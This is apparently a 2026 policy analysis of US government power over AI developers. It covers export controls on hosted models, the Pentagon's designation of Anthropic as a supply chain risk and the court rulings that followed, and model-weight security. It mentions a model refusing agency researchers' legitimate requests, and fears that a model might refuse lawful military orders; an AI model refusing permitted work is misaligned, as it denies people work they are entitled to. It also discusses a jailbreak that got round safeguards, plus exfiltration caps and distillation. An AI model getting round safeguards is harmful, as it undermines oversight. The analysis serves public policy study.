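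If Anthropic's tests are right, the demonstration gave attackers nothing they could not get elsewhere, possibly from a Chinese model that no American export order could withdraw. The tests are less informative about whether a skilled attacker could have used the same opening to go further. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99 per cent of cases but also flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding. On the company's own account of the danger, users lost more from this change than they gained, though it helped to end the shutdown.

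Outsiders have been able to verify very little of either account. Three weeks after the models returned, Rasser wrote that it was unclear whether any third party had validated Amazon's claims. Anthropic ran its own comparison with other models. It reports that CAISI researchers examined the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. This would be important support if CAISI had published it. In its statements of June 12 and June 30, Anthropic did not address Sacks's claim of a refusal.

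Some observers suspected retaliation because the order came during Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reports that one court ruled for the company in August, and Law360's *DC Circ. Denies Anthropic's Security Risk Suit Against DOD* reports that another ruled for the government in September. Rozenshtein adds that the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with comparable cyber skills. This evidence is circumstantial, since officials who sincerely believed Sacks's account might have acted the same way because the report they received was about Fable 5.

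A common standard for rating jailbreaks would at least have given the two sides specific points to disagree about. Anthropic is drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score a jailbreak on four things: how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much effort an attacker needs to use it, and how easily people can find out about it. The dispute over Fable 5 was mostly about the first two.

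### The legal basis of the letter

Lutnick cited two provisions, and neither fits the order well. The first, 15 C.F.R. § 744.22, allows BIS to send an is-informed letter about an export that poses an unacceptable risk of military-intelligence use by specified countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela. But Lutnick restricted citizens of every foreign country, and Harvard Law Review points out that he did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models enabled.

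The second, 50 U.S.C. § 4817(b)(1), is part of the 2018 statute and allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. It is broader because it is not limited to a short list of hostile countries. The four House members asked whether Commerce had followed the interagency and public-notice process set out in the next paragraph of the statute. Commerce might reply that interim controls exist for urgent cases, but then it should be able to explain why this one was urgent.

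Both provisions also presuppose an export. Four situations show how much depends on what a company has actually released, and to whom.

**A foreign employee handles the weights in California.** Here the employee receives the technology itself. Rozenshtein considers weights the clearest fit for export control, and according to Harvard Law Review, access to them is probably a release. BIS took the same view in 2025, when it listed weights as technology (the "E" in 4E091). The access is therefore a deemed export, but it does not necessarily need a licence. If the employee is a Chinese citizen, it counts as an export to China, which § 744.22 covers. Because that rule concerns hostile military intelligence, it seems unlikely to cover access by a British citizen, which counts as an export to Britain, unless there is evidence that the weights would be passed on to another country.

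Control would also do the most damage to research in this situation. Rozenshtein warns that it could exclude some of the people who would repair a model's safeguards and, in the longer run, make it difficult for American developers to recruit abroad. Lutnick evidently saw the problem, since within two weeks he exempted Anthropic's foreign employees from the Mythos 5 restriction.

A user abroad who sends a prompt gets an answer but never sees the model's weights, architecture or source code. When BIS revised its definitions in 2016, it said that "merely seeing an item briefly" is not necessarily a release, and that "theoretical or potential access" is not a release. It has traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside the regulations. On this reading, the model is not exported when a lawyer in Toronto asks Fable 5 to summarise a contract. The same reasoning applies to a foreign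 student in Boston, because a deemed export also requires a release. Harvard Law Review concludes that without a release, Commerce had no authority to restrict foreign nationals inside the United States.

The department's best reply is probably distillation, which means training a copy of a model on its answers. If a foreign laboratory can do this, access begins to resemble possession, and Anthropic has itself accused DeepSeek and other foreign laboratories of extracting its models' abilities this way. Harvard Law Review responds by comparing distillation to the reverse engineering of ordinary software. Computers run object code, which people mostly cannot read, but an expert can sometimes work back from it to the readable source code that programmers wrote. The regulations still expressly leave object code out of the deemed-export rule. The comparison is persuasive but imperfect, since distillation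 may be much easier than reverse engineering. Even so, distillation takes an enormous number of questions, so it would justify limits on heavy users or on known competitors much better than a ban on every foreigner.

**The model's answer contains controlled information.** Suppose a model explains how to build a cyberattack tool that needs an export licence. The regulations define "technology" to include information necessary for the development or use of a controlled item. Rozenshtein argues that the answer might therefore count as technology. The release is obvious in this case because the answer appears on the user's screen.

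This theory avoids the main difficulty with hosted access, but the letter did not use it. Lutnick named the two models as the controlled items and did not mention particular kinds of answer. A ban on all access would have to rest on answers the models might give in future, which again looks like potential access. It would also depend on whether Anthropic's filters worked, which the two sides disputed. The theory is also rather broad, because if a dangerous answer is an export, so is the same answer from GPT-5.5 or in a consultant's email.

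Publishing a model's weights is the most complete form of release, because anyone can download them. But § 734.7 excludes published material from the export regulations, reflecting the free-speech principle that people may share information openly. The Diffusion Rule did not control open weights either. The practical reason, according to *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026), is that nobody can contain such weights once they are public.

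Harvard Law Review suggests that the exclusion might even have protected Fable 5 as widely disseminated software. This argument seems weaker, because Fable 5's many users did not have copies of it. If export law did cover hosted access but exempted publication, a developer could avoid the controls by publishing the weights, and the government would have encouraged the riskier choice.

Sanctions law would not easily solve these problems. The Treasury uses the International Emergency Economic Powers Act to restrict some cloud services to Russia, but that act bars the president from restricting "informational materials", which arguably include a model's answers.

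### Remote access in Congress and in the November rule

In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to foreigners' remote use of controlled American technology. Rozenshtein takes the bill as a sign that existing law does not cover such use. The bill is some evidence for that reading, but legislators also pass bills to remove doubt, and one chamber's vote cannot determine what the 2018 statute means.

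BIS then found a way to control remote use without waiting for Congress. In mid-November it issued a rule on advanced chips, which Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) describes as written by and at the direction of the Treasury and the National Security Council. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains how it works:

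1. A supplier must find out whether the chips are going to a data centre that will rent computing power to companies based in China or other listed places.
2. If the data centre will give such companies access to more than 12 million units of total processing performance, BIS's measure of chip capacity, the supplier needs a licence.
3. If the data centre takes on such customers later, its owner needs authorisation, although the chips are already installed.
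4. Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days from the rule's effective date to get a licence.

The rule requires a licence to ship a physical object, so BIS does not have to claim that renting a computer is an export. It also names the countries, sets a numerical threshold and invites comments until January 19, 2027. The June letter had none of these features. But this approach is hard to apply to hosted models, because a Chinese company that queries Fable 5 might use only servers in Virginia, whereas one that rents chips in Malaysia uses hardware that left the United States under some form of control.

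The same rule finally repealed the Diffusion Rule, including entry 4E091. The control list no longer has an entry specifically for model weights, so a future order against a developer would probably have to rely on another is-informed letter or a new rule.

### The lawsuit that ended without a ruling

On June 23, 2026, Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer, brought the first court challenge to the letter. The American company makes software for litigators and employs Canadian developers who work from Canada. It told the federal court in Washington that losing Fable 5 had caused "immediate, irreparable and existential" harm, according to Business Standard's *AI startup sues US over export curbs on Anthropic's advanced models*. Its chief executive, Arthur Rothrock, feared a precedent, asking "Who's to say they can't do this any other time against another company".

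According to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026), Legion argued that the directive exceeded the 2018 statute and the emergency-powers act. Legion also argued that Fable 5 and its answers were informational materials. Canadians made a good test case because § 744.22 concerns the military intelligence of hostile countries, and few people would consider Canada hostile.

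Sawicki (2026) reported on July 7, in *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted*, that Legion voluntarily dropped the case after Commerce withdrew the restriction. No judge decided whether access is an export. According to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, Diana Shutzer, one of Legion's lawyers, said the question had been whether an agency could shut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process".

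The same thing could easily happen again. A company whose main product is offline loses customers every day, so it has a strong reason to accept conditions quickly. The government can also withdraw a letter before a court decides whether it is lawful. The Commerce Department would then keep a power that no judge has ruled on.

### Export controls as a threat

In October 2026 Emil Michael, a Pentagon official and vice chair of the Super Intelligence Force, went further than Lutnick. The Information's *Pentagon’s Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don’t Cooperate* reports that he vowed to use a range of executive tools, including export controls, to restrain AI companies that do not cooperate with the government.

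A restriction based on a jailbreak can end once the company fixes the fault, but one based on a lack of cooperation lasts until officials are satisfied, and the developer may not know what would satisfy them. The threat of such a restriction also affects voluntary arrangements such as the June 2 testing process, because a company can reasonably wonder whether declining to take part would count as a failure to cooperate.

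The libertarian Cato Institute objects that no statute or guideline specifically confines such powers to the riskier uses of AI. The executive does not have to meet a set threshold or publish its reasons, and companies cannot appeal. Cato fears that a president could punish a developer for its model's output by calling the model a security risk if he considers it "too woke". It also describes Michael's statement as possible "jawboning", in which officials use threats to obtain agreements they could not order.

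Cato is right that officials have wide discretion in practice, but its objection is too strong if taken literally, because Congress has not given them unlimited discretion. The statute and regulation that Lutnick cited contain limits, and Legion was able to sue without an official explanation. But those limits did little in June. Officials used a provision about certain countries' military intelligence to impose a worldwide restriction, and the dispute ended before anyone could test it.

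On November 4, Michael said he planned to publish, within a week or two, all the laws and regulations that apply to American AI developers, according to the Straits Times' *US Pentagon chief tech officer says government will detail laws*. He presented this partly as a way to forestall Congress, where "535 legislators" might write something that could "kill the industry". A list of existing powers would help companies see what the government could do to them. They would also need to know what conduct would lead it to act, which is unlikely to be clear from statutes written mostly before hosted AI models existed.

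## Military contracts and who sets the terms of use

A government that buys a model gains influence over it without a licensing law or export order, especially if the company depends on the government's business. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon began over one contract clause and has led to two largely conflicting court judgments.

### How buying a model gives the state influence

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) recounts how Anthropic became a military supplier. American intelligence and defence agencies began using Claude in 2024, and in March 2025 the Pentagon started using Claude Gov, a set of models for national security work. The Pentagon granted Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 awarded it an agreement worth up to $200 million over two years.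 A clearance gives a company access to a market that few competitors can enter, but the government can revoke that clearance.

Classified deployment moves control from the supplier to the customer. After Anthropic hands over a finished model, it cannot see the Pentagon's prompts, alter the model or switch it off. Anthropic can still limit use by training the model to refuse certain tasks or by writing restrictions into the contract. But it has no technical means of enforcing the contract and cannot directly see how the Pentagon uses the model.

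The contract was worth at most $100 million a year. Anthropic told the court that full exclusion could cost it "multiple billions of dollars" of revenue in 2026, at least twenty times as much, because defence contractors also build Claude into their products. This is the company's own estimate, made in a lawsuit, but it shows why exclusion was a much stronger threat than losing the contract.

### How developers relaxed their rules

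Four leading developers, including OpenAI, Meta and Google, loosened their rules on military use between January 2024 and February 2025. OpenAI's usage policies prohibited "military and warfare" uses until January 2024, when the company deleted those words but kept a ban on using its services to develop weapons. Meta prohibited military use of its open-weight Llama models, but in November 2024 it made an exception for American national security agencies and their contractors. In its 2018 AI Principles, Google listed applications it would not pursue, including weapons and surveillance that violates international norms. It removed the list in February 2025.

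In June 2024, Anthropic announced exceptions that let selected government agencies use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence, but not to design weapons, conduct domestic surveillance or carry out malicious cyber operations. By January 2026, its policy for the Pentagon's suppliers also permitted offensive cyber operations. RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026) lists weapons development as another permitted use.

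All four companies could make these changes without asking anyone. A restriction that a company can drop when a customer objects gives the public little protection, even if the company adopted it sincerely.

### The dispute, September 2025 to March 2026

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform. The Pentagon told the company to remove all its restrictions and accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop all but two, which covered lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" into every contract for AI services, so Anthropic was now asking for an exception to a general rule.

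Amodei negotiated with Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering. Michael says that on December 4 Anthropic's leaders told him the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its restrictions. If so, he had good reason to object, because an officer under missile attack cannot wait for a supplier's approval. He also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation. According to RedState, press reports that Anthropic put in the court record identify the operation as the January capture of Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro. Amodei told the Pentagon that the company did not object to that use.

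Hegseth met Amodei on February 24 and gave him until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept all lawful uses of Claude. If Anthropic refused, Hegseth would designate it a supply chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. Amodei refused publicly on February 26, writing that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree.

At 3:47 p.m. on February 27, before the deadline, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with six months for the Pentagon and others to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and barred any company that did business with the military from conducting "any commercial activity" with Anthropic.

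The formal justification came afterwards, in a four-page memorandum from Michael dated March 2 and a determination that Hegseth signed on March 3. On the morning of March 4, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest contract draft: "I think we are very close here." That same day, Anthropic received the letter designating it a supply chain risk.

### Two statutes and two rulings

Hegseth had relied on two statutes, so Anthropic sued in two courts on March 9. The statutes' definitions differ in a few words, and National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* shows them side by side.

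| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who poses the risk | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage, add malicious functions or "otherwise subvert" a system | Sabotage, add malicious functions, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" a product |
| Court | Federal district court, San Francisco | Federal appeals court, Washington (the D.C. Circuit) |
| Ruling | Designation unlawful, August 27, 2026 | Designation lawful, by two votes to one, September 25, 2026 |

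Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco suspended the government's measures on March 26 and ruled against most of them in August. She held that a supplier openly insisting on its contract terms is not an adversary planning sabotage. By then the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model and was relying on a lack of trust in the company. Lin also found that officials had denied Anthropic a hearing and had violated the First Amendment by punishing it for its public criticism.

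Part of her evidence of retaliation is that the punishment came the day after Amodei's public refusal, but Hegseth had set that date three days earlier, which weakens the point. The breadth of the measures is more persuasive, because a dispute about two military uses hardly explains why a company that sells boots to the army should have to stop using Claude for its accounting.

In April, the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk. Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* quotes the court's reluctance to manage military procurement "during an active military conflict". In September, Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that Anthropic manipulates Claude whenever it trains the model to refuse a task. myMotherLode's *Federal court says Pentagon can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*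 reports that he did not doubt the company's "noble intentions", but thought the statute concerned "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

The majority needed only to find Hegseth's fears reasonable. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the majority cited Claude's refusal to answer researchers at one agency and Anthropic's objection to a possible operation. Lin had given similar evidence little weight. The refusals she examined were at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic had worked promptly to fix the problem.

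Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) notes that the government had abandoned its claim that Anthropic could manipulate Claude Gov after deployment. The remaining danger is that a future version might refuse an order. The Pentagon tests each new model before using it. These tests should reveal common refusals but could miss one that occurs only in a rare combat situation.

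Under Katsas's reading of "manipulate", any major AI developer could meet this part of the definition, because they all train their models to refuse some requests. The Pentagon would still have to show that exclusion was necessary and that no milder measure was reasonably available. In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's words describe a different kind of threat. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, who dissented, thought the statute required malicious intent.

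The two courts' readings of the statutes are compatible, and the D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's. Their views of the First Amendment are much harder to reconcile. Lin saw the officials' actions as punishment for what Anthropic said, while the D.C. Circuit majority saw them as a response to its refusal of contract terms, a view summarized in the title of Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026).

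For now the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' defence work, but the September ruling does not bar Claude from the rest of the government or revive Hegseth's ban on unrelated business. Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case on October 13, and the government opposed the request on November 18 (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to grant the rehearing because it has reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive since 2018.

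### The threat to use the Defense Production Act

Hegseth threatened to use the Defense Production Act but chose the designation instead. Lin pointed out that the two threats contradict each other, because using the Act would have treated Anthropic as essential to national security, while the designation treats it as a danger.

The Act's priority orders, which a company must normally accept, suit a factory that already makes the shells the army wants. They are harder to apply to Hegseth's demand, which was for Claude on different terms. The Commerce Department's regulations normally let a supplier reject an order if the buyer will not meet its "regularly established terms of sale", or if the order is for something it does not supply. Anthropic could have argued that its two restrictions were such terms, though the department can direct a supplier to accept anyway. An order to retrain Claude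 so that it no longer refused certain tasks would go further, because the government would be demanding a product that did not exist.

### The case for the government and the case for the supplier

The Pentagon holds that an elected government, acting within the law, should decide how the armed forces fight. Hegseth told Anthropic that no vendor would "hold any veto power" over his department. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, accepts that a company may "criticize the government and decline its business", but objects to a company taking on a critical military role while reserving control over lawful uses.

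Anthropic holds that a supplier may refuse uses that it judges unsafe or that existing law does not adequately restrain. Amodei agreed that the Pentagon, "not private companies, makes military decisions", and repeatedly offered to help it move to another supplier. Staff at OpenAI and Google, acting in their personal capacities, filed a brief supporting Anthropic, although Hegseth had said that other vendors never raised such concerns.

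A company's right to refuse and the Pentagon's right to choose another supplier can coexist. But the Pentagon also buys Claude indirectly, inside its contractors' products, so declining to sign with Anthropic does not keep the model out of what it buys. This is a fair argument for an exclusion limited to defence work. Michael used a version of it on November 20, when, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), he told CNBC that Anthropic forbids battlefield management and weapons development. The second example, weapons development, conflicts with RedState's account of what the company permits, though he may have meant the stricter commercial policy.

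### Mass domestic surveillance

A contract term allowing "all lawful uses" protects the public only as well as the law does. American agencies can buy some commercial data about people's movements without a warrant, and the intelligence community acknowledged such purchases in a report released in 2023. An agency would once have needed many analysts to combine millions of these records into profiles of individuals. A capable model could do much of that work, although Congress has passed no new law to permit it. Amodei made this argument to the Pentagon, writing that AI changes surveillance "in ways that existing law was not written to address".

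A military use of AI can be lawful because Congress approved it or merely because Congress never considered it. In the second case, a supplier that prohibits the use is not overruling a democratic decision, which weakens the argument that elected government should set the terms.

But Anthropic's refusal would not protect Americans very well either, because the company cannot see how the Pentagon uses its model, and another developer can sell a model without the restriction. Only legislation would bind every agency and supplier, and it would also address the complaint that unelected executives are making policy.

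### Weapons that select their own targets

Anthropic objected mainly that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, given how serious a mistake would be. A developer is well placed to judge this because it knows how its models fail. A developer that refuses a use on these grounds is no more claiming authority over the military than an engine maker that refuses to certify an engine above a certain altitude.

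The Pentagon can reply that it has its own testers and that commanders routinely accept risks no civilian customer would. Speed can also matter more than human approval. Ships already carry guns that can fire automatically at incoming missiles, because a sailor may react too slowly. The 2023 version of the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" and senior review of many autonomous weapons. It does not require a person to approve each target, so some weapons that Anthropic wanted to exclude could be lawful.

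The Pentagon's claim is stronger on weapons than on surveillance, because choosing weapons is ordinary military business and better models could remove the supplier's main objection. On surveillance, better models make the problem worse. However, the department can rewrite the safeguards in a directive on its own, but needs the supplier's agreement to change a contract, so the supplier's restriction has some value while models remain unreliable.

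### When the regulator is also the customer

The argument from catastrophic risk relies on the state to restrain dangerous uses, but in this dispute the state used its power to remove a restraint the developer wanted. Government control may still reduce the risk that a terrorist gets help with a pathogen, because the government does not want that to happen. It protects much less against surveillance or unreliable weapons when the government itself wants the capability.

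The same officials negotiate military contracts and review AI rules. Michael negotiated the military's terms with Anthropic and wrote the memorandum against the company. He now helps to lead the Super Intelligence Force's review of AI rules, and he has threatened uncooperative developers with export controls. A developer that disagrees with him over a contract has reason to worry about its next safety review. Congress could reduce this conflict of interest by giving safety decisions to an agency that does not buy weapons, and by forbidding that agency to penalise a company for declining a military contract.

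## Protecting model weights, research secrets and staff

Government testing, export letters and contract terms apply only to the developer that holds a model, not to a foreign intelligence service that has copied the weights. That service could run the model on its own computers, retrain it to remove the safeguards, and ignore any release date Washington had agreed with the developer. Theft therefore undermines the claim that state control can contain a dangerous capability.

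Theft would also disrupt plans to slow AI development. The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority* cites experts who put Chinese AI only 7 to 10 months behind American AI. Amodei wants the United States to use its lead to give itself time for safety work, but a single theft could remove much of that lead, perhaps without anyone noticing. Unreleased models are especially attractive targets because they can be more capable than any model on sale.

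### Weights, methods and distilled abilities

The main defences against theft of the weights are to keep them on a few guarded machines, let few people near them, and cap how fast data can leave. A cap works because weights are bulky. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up 8 × 10^12 bits. If the guarded machines can send out only 10 million bits a second, copying it takes 8 × 10^5 seconds, or about nine days, which gives the security team time to notice. (The figures are only for illustration.)

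Research methods are much smaller than model weights, and an engineer can memorize a good training recipe. They may also stay useful for longer than a stolen model, since they help to build the next one. Amy Kremer, who chairs the campaign group Humans First, has argued that a spy need not steal a whole model and can "just find out what they're working on". Caps on outgoing data do little to prevent this, so developers have to rely on background checks, searches of meeting rooms, and compartments that limit each employee to the information their work requires.

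Developers can guard against distillation, which needs no break-in, by verifying who their customers are, looking for accounts that act together, and limiting what answers reveal about the model's reasoning.

In *America Must Protect Its Training Data*, Dagher (2026) points out that American firms openly sell training data to Chinese laboratories, and argues that the government could stop these sales under existing law.

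### RAND's five security levels

In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), Sella Nevo and colleagues at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, defined five security levels according to the kind of attacker each should probably stop.

| Level | Attacker | Approximate scale of the operation |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | An amateur | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | A professional hacker looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
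| SL3 | A criminal syndicate or an insider | Ten experienced people, several months, up to $1 million |
| SL4 | A leading state's cyber agency on a routine operation | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
| SL5 | The same kind of agency on a top-priority operation | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

The attacker's assumed budget rises a hundredfold between SL4 and SL5, and RAND thought that developers would need help from national security agencies to reach SL5. Insider threats are first covered at SL3, but states can recruit insiders too, so a developer that has protected itself against disgruntled employees may still be exposed to an employee working for a foreign government.

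Developers have made more modest claims. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under its AI Safety Level 3 standard, which aimed to stop criminals and other non-state groups from stealing the weights but did not cover the most sophisticated states and insiders. That is roughly RAND's third security level (SL3), or a little below it. Google DeepMind's safety framework of February 2025 recommended SL4 for a future model that could fully automate AI research, and lower levels for several other dangerous abilities. Both predate the models of 2026, whose cyber skills made theft a more serious worry. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, concludes from the leading companies' public commitments that they do not plan to secure their systems robustly.

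These are the companies' own accounts of their security, and outsiders would have trouble checking them. Brackett (2026) warns in *Supply chain* that there is no meaningful consensus on how to judge whether AI infrastructure is trustworthy. A Top Secret clearance like the one the Pentagon granted Anthropic concerns the handling of classified information and does not certify that commercial weights are protected. The auditors whom signatories of the September accord must hire will assess whether AI systems behave as intended, not whether a spy could copy them.

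### A proven theft and an alleged one

The clearest proven case is Linwei Ding's. According to the Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, Ding uploaded more than 2,000 pages of Google's confidential material to his personal cloud account between about May 2022 and April 2023. The material described Google's AI chips, its network cards, and the software that makes thousands of chips work together as a supercomputer. The trial evidence concerned these research secrets, not model weights. While still at Google, Ding founded an AI company in China and told potential investors that he could copy and modify Google's technology.

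In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade-secret theft. Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage convictions in August, Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reported. The espionage charge requires proof that the thief knew or intended that a foreign government would benefit. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* quotes Chhabria's finding that prosecutors had not proved this for the months when Ding was uploading the files. Ding applied later, in late 2023, to a government talent programme in Shanghai, promising to help China's computing infrastructure catch up.

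Linwei Ding's trade-secret convictions stand. NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?* reports that Judge Chhabria sentenced him on September 1 to 12 months less a day, above the standard range of zero to six months. The case proves that an insider took valuable secrets for a business in China, but not that the Chinese government was behind the theft, which is how officials presented it in January.

The case also shows that the method can be ordinary. Ding used a cloud account, and prosecutors said an intern used his ID card to make him appear to be at the office while he was in China. Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* quotes the phrase "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble" from the August ruling. If such an effort could go on for about a year inside Google, a competent intelligence service would presumably do better.

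The second case is still an allegation. On September 30, 2026, OpenAI found an audio recorder wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room. National Herald's *US charges OpenAI engineer over alleged attempt to record confidential meetings* reports that the FBI arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, a 35-year-old engineer and Saudi citizen, on October 9. Prosecutors charged him with using or attempting to use a device to intercept conversations. They say cameras recorded him near the room, which he was not authorised to enter, and that security staff found a similar recorder in a bag he had left elsewhere in the building.

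OpenAI dismissed Alfozan and said it had no indication that he had improperly accessed weights, source code or customer data, according to The Korea Times' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026). Attorney General Todd Blanche called the incident an alleged attempt "by a Saudi national" to steal sensitive communications. But the complaint does not establish that the Saudi government took part or explain what Alfozan would have done with the recordings.

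### The evidence on distillation

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of distilling Claude on an industrial scale. It counted more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and attributed over 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax, about 3.4 million to Moonshot and about 150,000 to DeepSeek. The same month OpenAI told a congressional committee that DeepSeek was still distilling American models.

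Anthropic's figures show why this is hard to stop. They average about 670 exchanges per account, which a moderately busy customer might send, so the company has to detect groups of linked accounts rather than individual ones. It said it did this using IP addresses, account metadata and shared infrastructure.

This is better evidence than a general suspicion, but it comes from the accuser, which competes with these firms and holds the logs. The number of exchanges also does not measure how much the Chinese models gained from them. Sixteen million answers could be central to a new model's training or a small supplement to other data.

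### Claims that go beyond the cases

*America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) asserts that the Chinese Communist Party has "almost certainly" penetrated all the frontier laboratories. Wiblin considers it "entirely possible" that the Chinese government is already stealing weights, which would give it fuller access to some models than the US government has. Neither the proven theft nor the alleged one involved weights, and evidence of distillation does not show that anyone broke in.

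A lack of public cases is only weak reassurance, because successful spies stay hidden and counterintelligence agencies rarely publish what they find. But it doesn't justify saying that spies are "almost certainly" stealing secrets either. How much this uncertainty matters depends on the remedy. Better physical and digital security is worth buying even if theft is only fairly likely, since theft would do great harm and the security measures would hurt nobody. Excluding people from jobs does hurt them, so it needs stronger evidence.

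War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* (2025) argues that China could gain a strategic monopoly on power if espionage helped it build advanced AI first, and that high-risk models need military-grade security. Its author has written extensively about the harms of government secrecy, which makes the conclusion more striking, but it rests on a forecast of what advanced AI will do.

### What the government could require

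The Institute for Progress gives two reasons why companies spend too little on security. The first is that a breach harms other people as well as the company. For example, if a foreign state planted a backdoor in a model for use in wartime, the developer's profits would not suffer in peacetime. The second is that a company that spends heavily on security falls behind rivals that do not. Both are standard arguments for regulation, and they apply even to developers that sincerely want to protect their models.

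The federal government has so far responded by offering companies help. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which Trump signed on June 5, gave defence, energy and intelligence officials until October 3 to develop partnerships with "willing private-sector companies". The help may include threat intelligence, joint exercises in attacking AI systems, personnel vetting, research that companies cannot undertake alone, and better protection for data centres. The memorandum specifically mentions "malicious distillation attacks". It sets no minimum level of security for a developer that declines.

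In *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies*, published on November 30, Feldman, Xiao and Dagher (2026) want Washington to treat the laboratories' security as a national security responsibility rather than "a private business decision". They address their proposals to the president, which is practical while Congress is divided, although a president who dislikes regulation may prefer offering help to imposing requirements. The principle leaves open who pays and who decides. A developer keeps control of its work if the state only pays for guards and advice, but gives up some control if the state sets the rules for who may enter the building, because those rules affect who can do the research.

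Two other proposals would make something developers want conditional on better security. The Future of Life Institute (2025), an advocacy group, suggested giving AI companies privileged access to the electricity grid only if outsiders could verify their protection against foreign theft. Wiblin thinks Congress could require companies to fix their security before they train more powerful models, and expects bipartisan support. His proposal would be much stronger, since companies would in effect need a licence to train those models. Either proposal would need a test of adequate security that outsiders could apply, and Brackett complains that outsiders have not agreed on one.

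### The Justice Department's task force

The Justice Department announced a Super Intelligence Task Force on November 5, under a memorandum dated October 13. Bracewell's *The Implications Of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) lists its six tasks:

- organise the department's criminal and civil enforcement involving AI;
- keep its offices from interfering with one another's cases;
- recommend enforcement priorities;
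- act as the main contact for the White House's Super Intelligence Force;
- take over an earlier AI task force and coordinate the civil suits that the department brings;
- write guidance on prosecutions and compliance, and advise on legislation.

The task force's members include the FBI and the Justice Department's National Security Division. It has asked prosecutors to notify it when they seek to open an AI investigation and before they bring charges or settle. The law firm Bracewell sees no separate approval requirement but expects the extra step to slow cases. Coordination might still help in a case like Ding's, where the charge of helping a foreign government failed but the theft charge succeeded.

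The remit covers fraud and other misuse of AI as well as theft. The earlier task force existed to challenge state AI laws, so the same body will prosecute people who steal from AI developers and fight states that try to regulate those developers. Prosecution usually comes after the loss, so while a prison sentence may deter other engineers, it cannot recover a file that has been copied to another country.

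### Vetting and excluding foreign staff

Mint reported that Humans First has called for closer attention to foreign nationals at AI companies. The known cases give limited support to screening by nationality. Ding became a lawful permanent resident in 2021, before the thefts, and Mint describes Alfozan as a permanent resident too, so the rule on deemed exports to foreign employees would have covered neither man. Ahmad Abouammo, who took bribes to pass Twitter users' private data to Saudi officials, was an American citizen, according to Straight Arrow News' *Former Twitter worker found guilty of spying for Saudi Arabia*, so even a ban on foreigners would not have applied to him.

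Checks on conduct fit these cases better. Ding concealed his ties to two Chinese companies, and Abouammo took money from a foreign government. Requiring staff to disclose outside work and income, with occasional checks, addresses both cases directly and also covers Americans.

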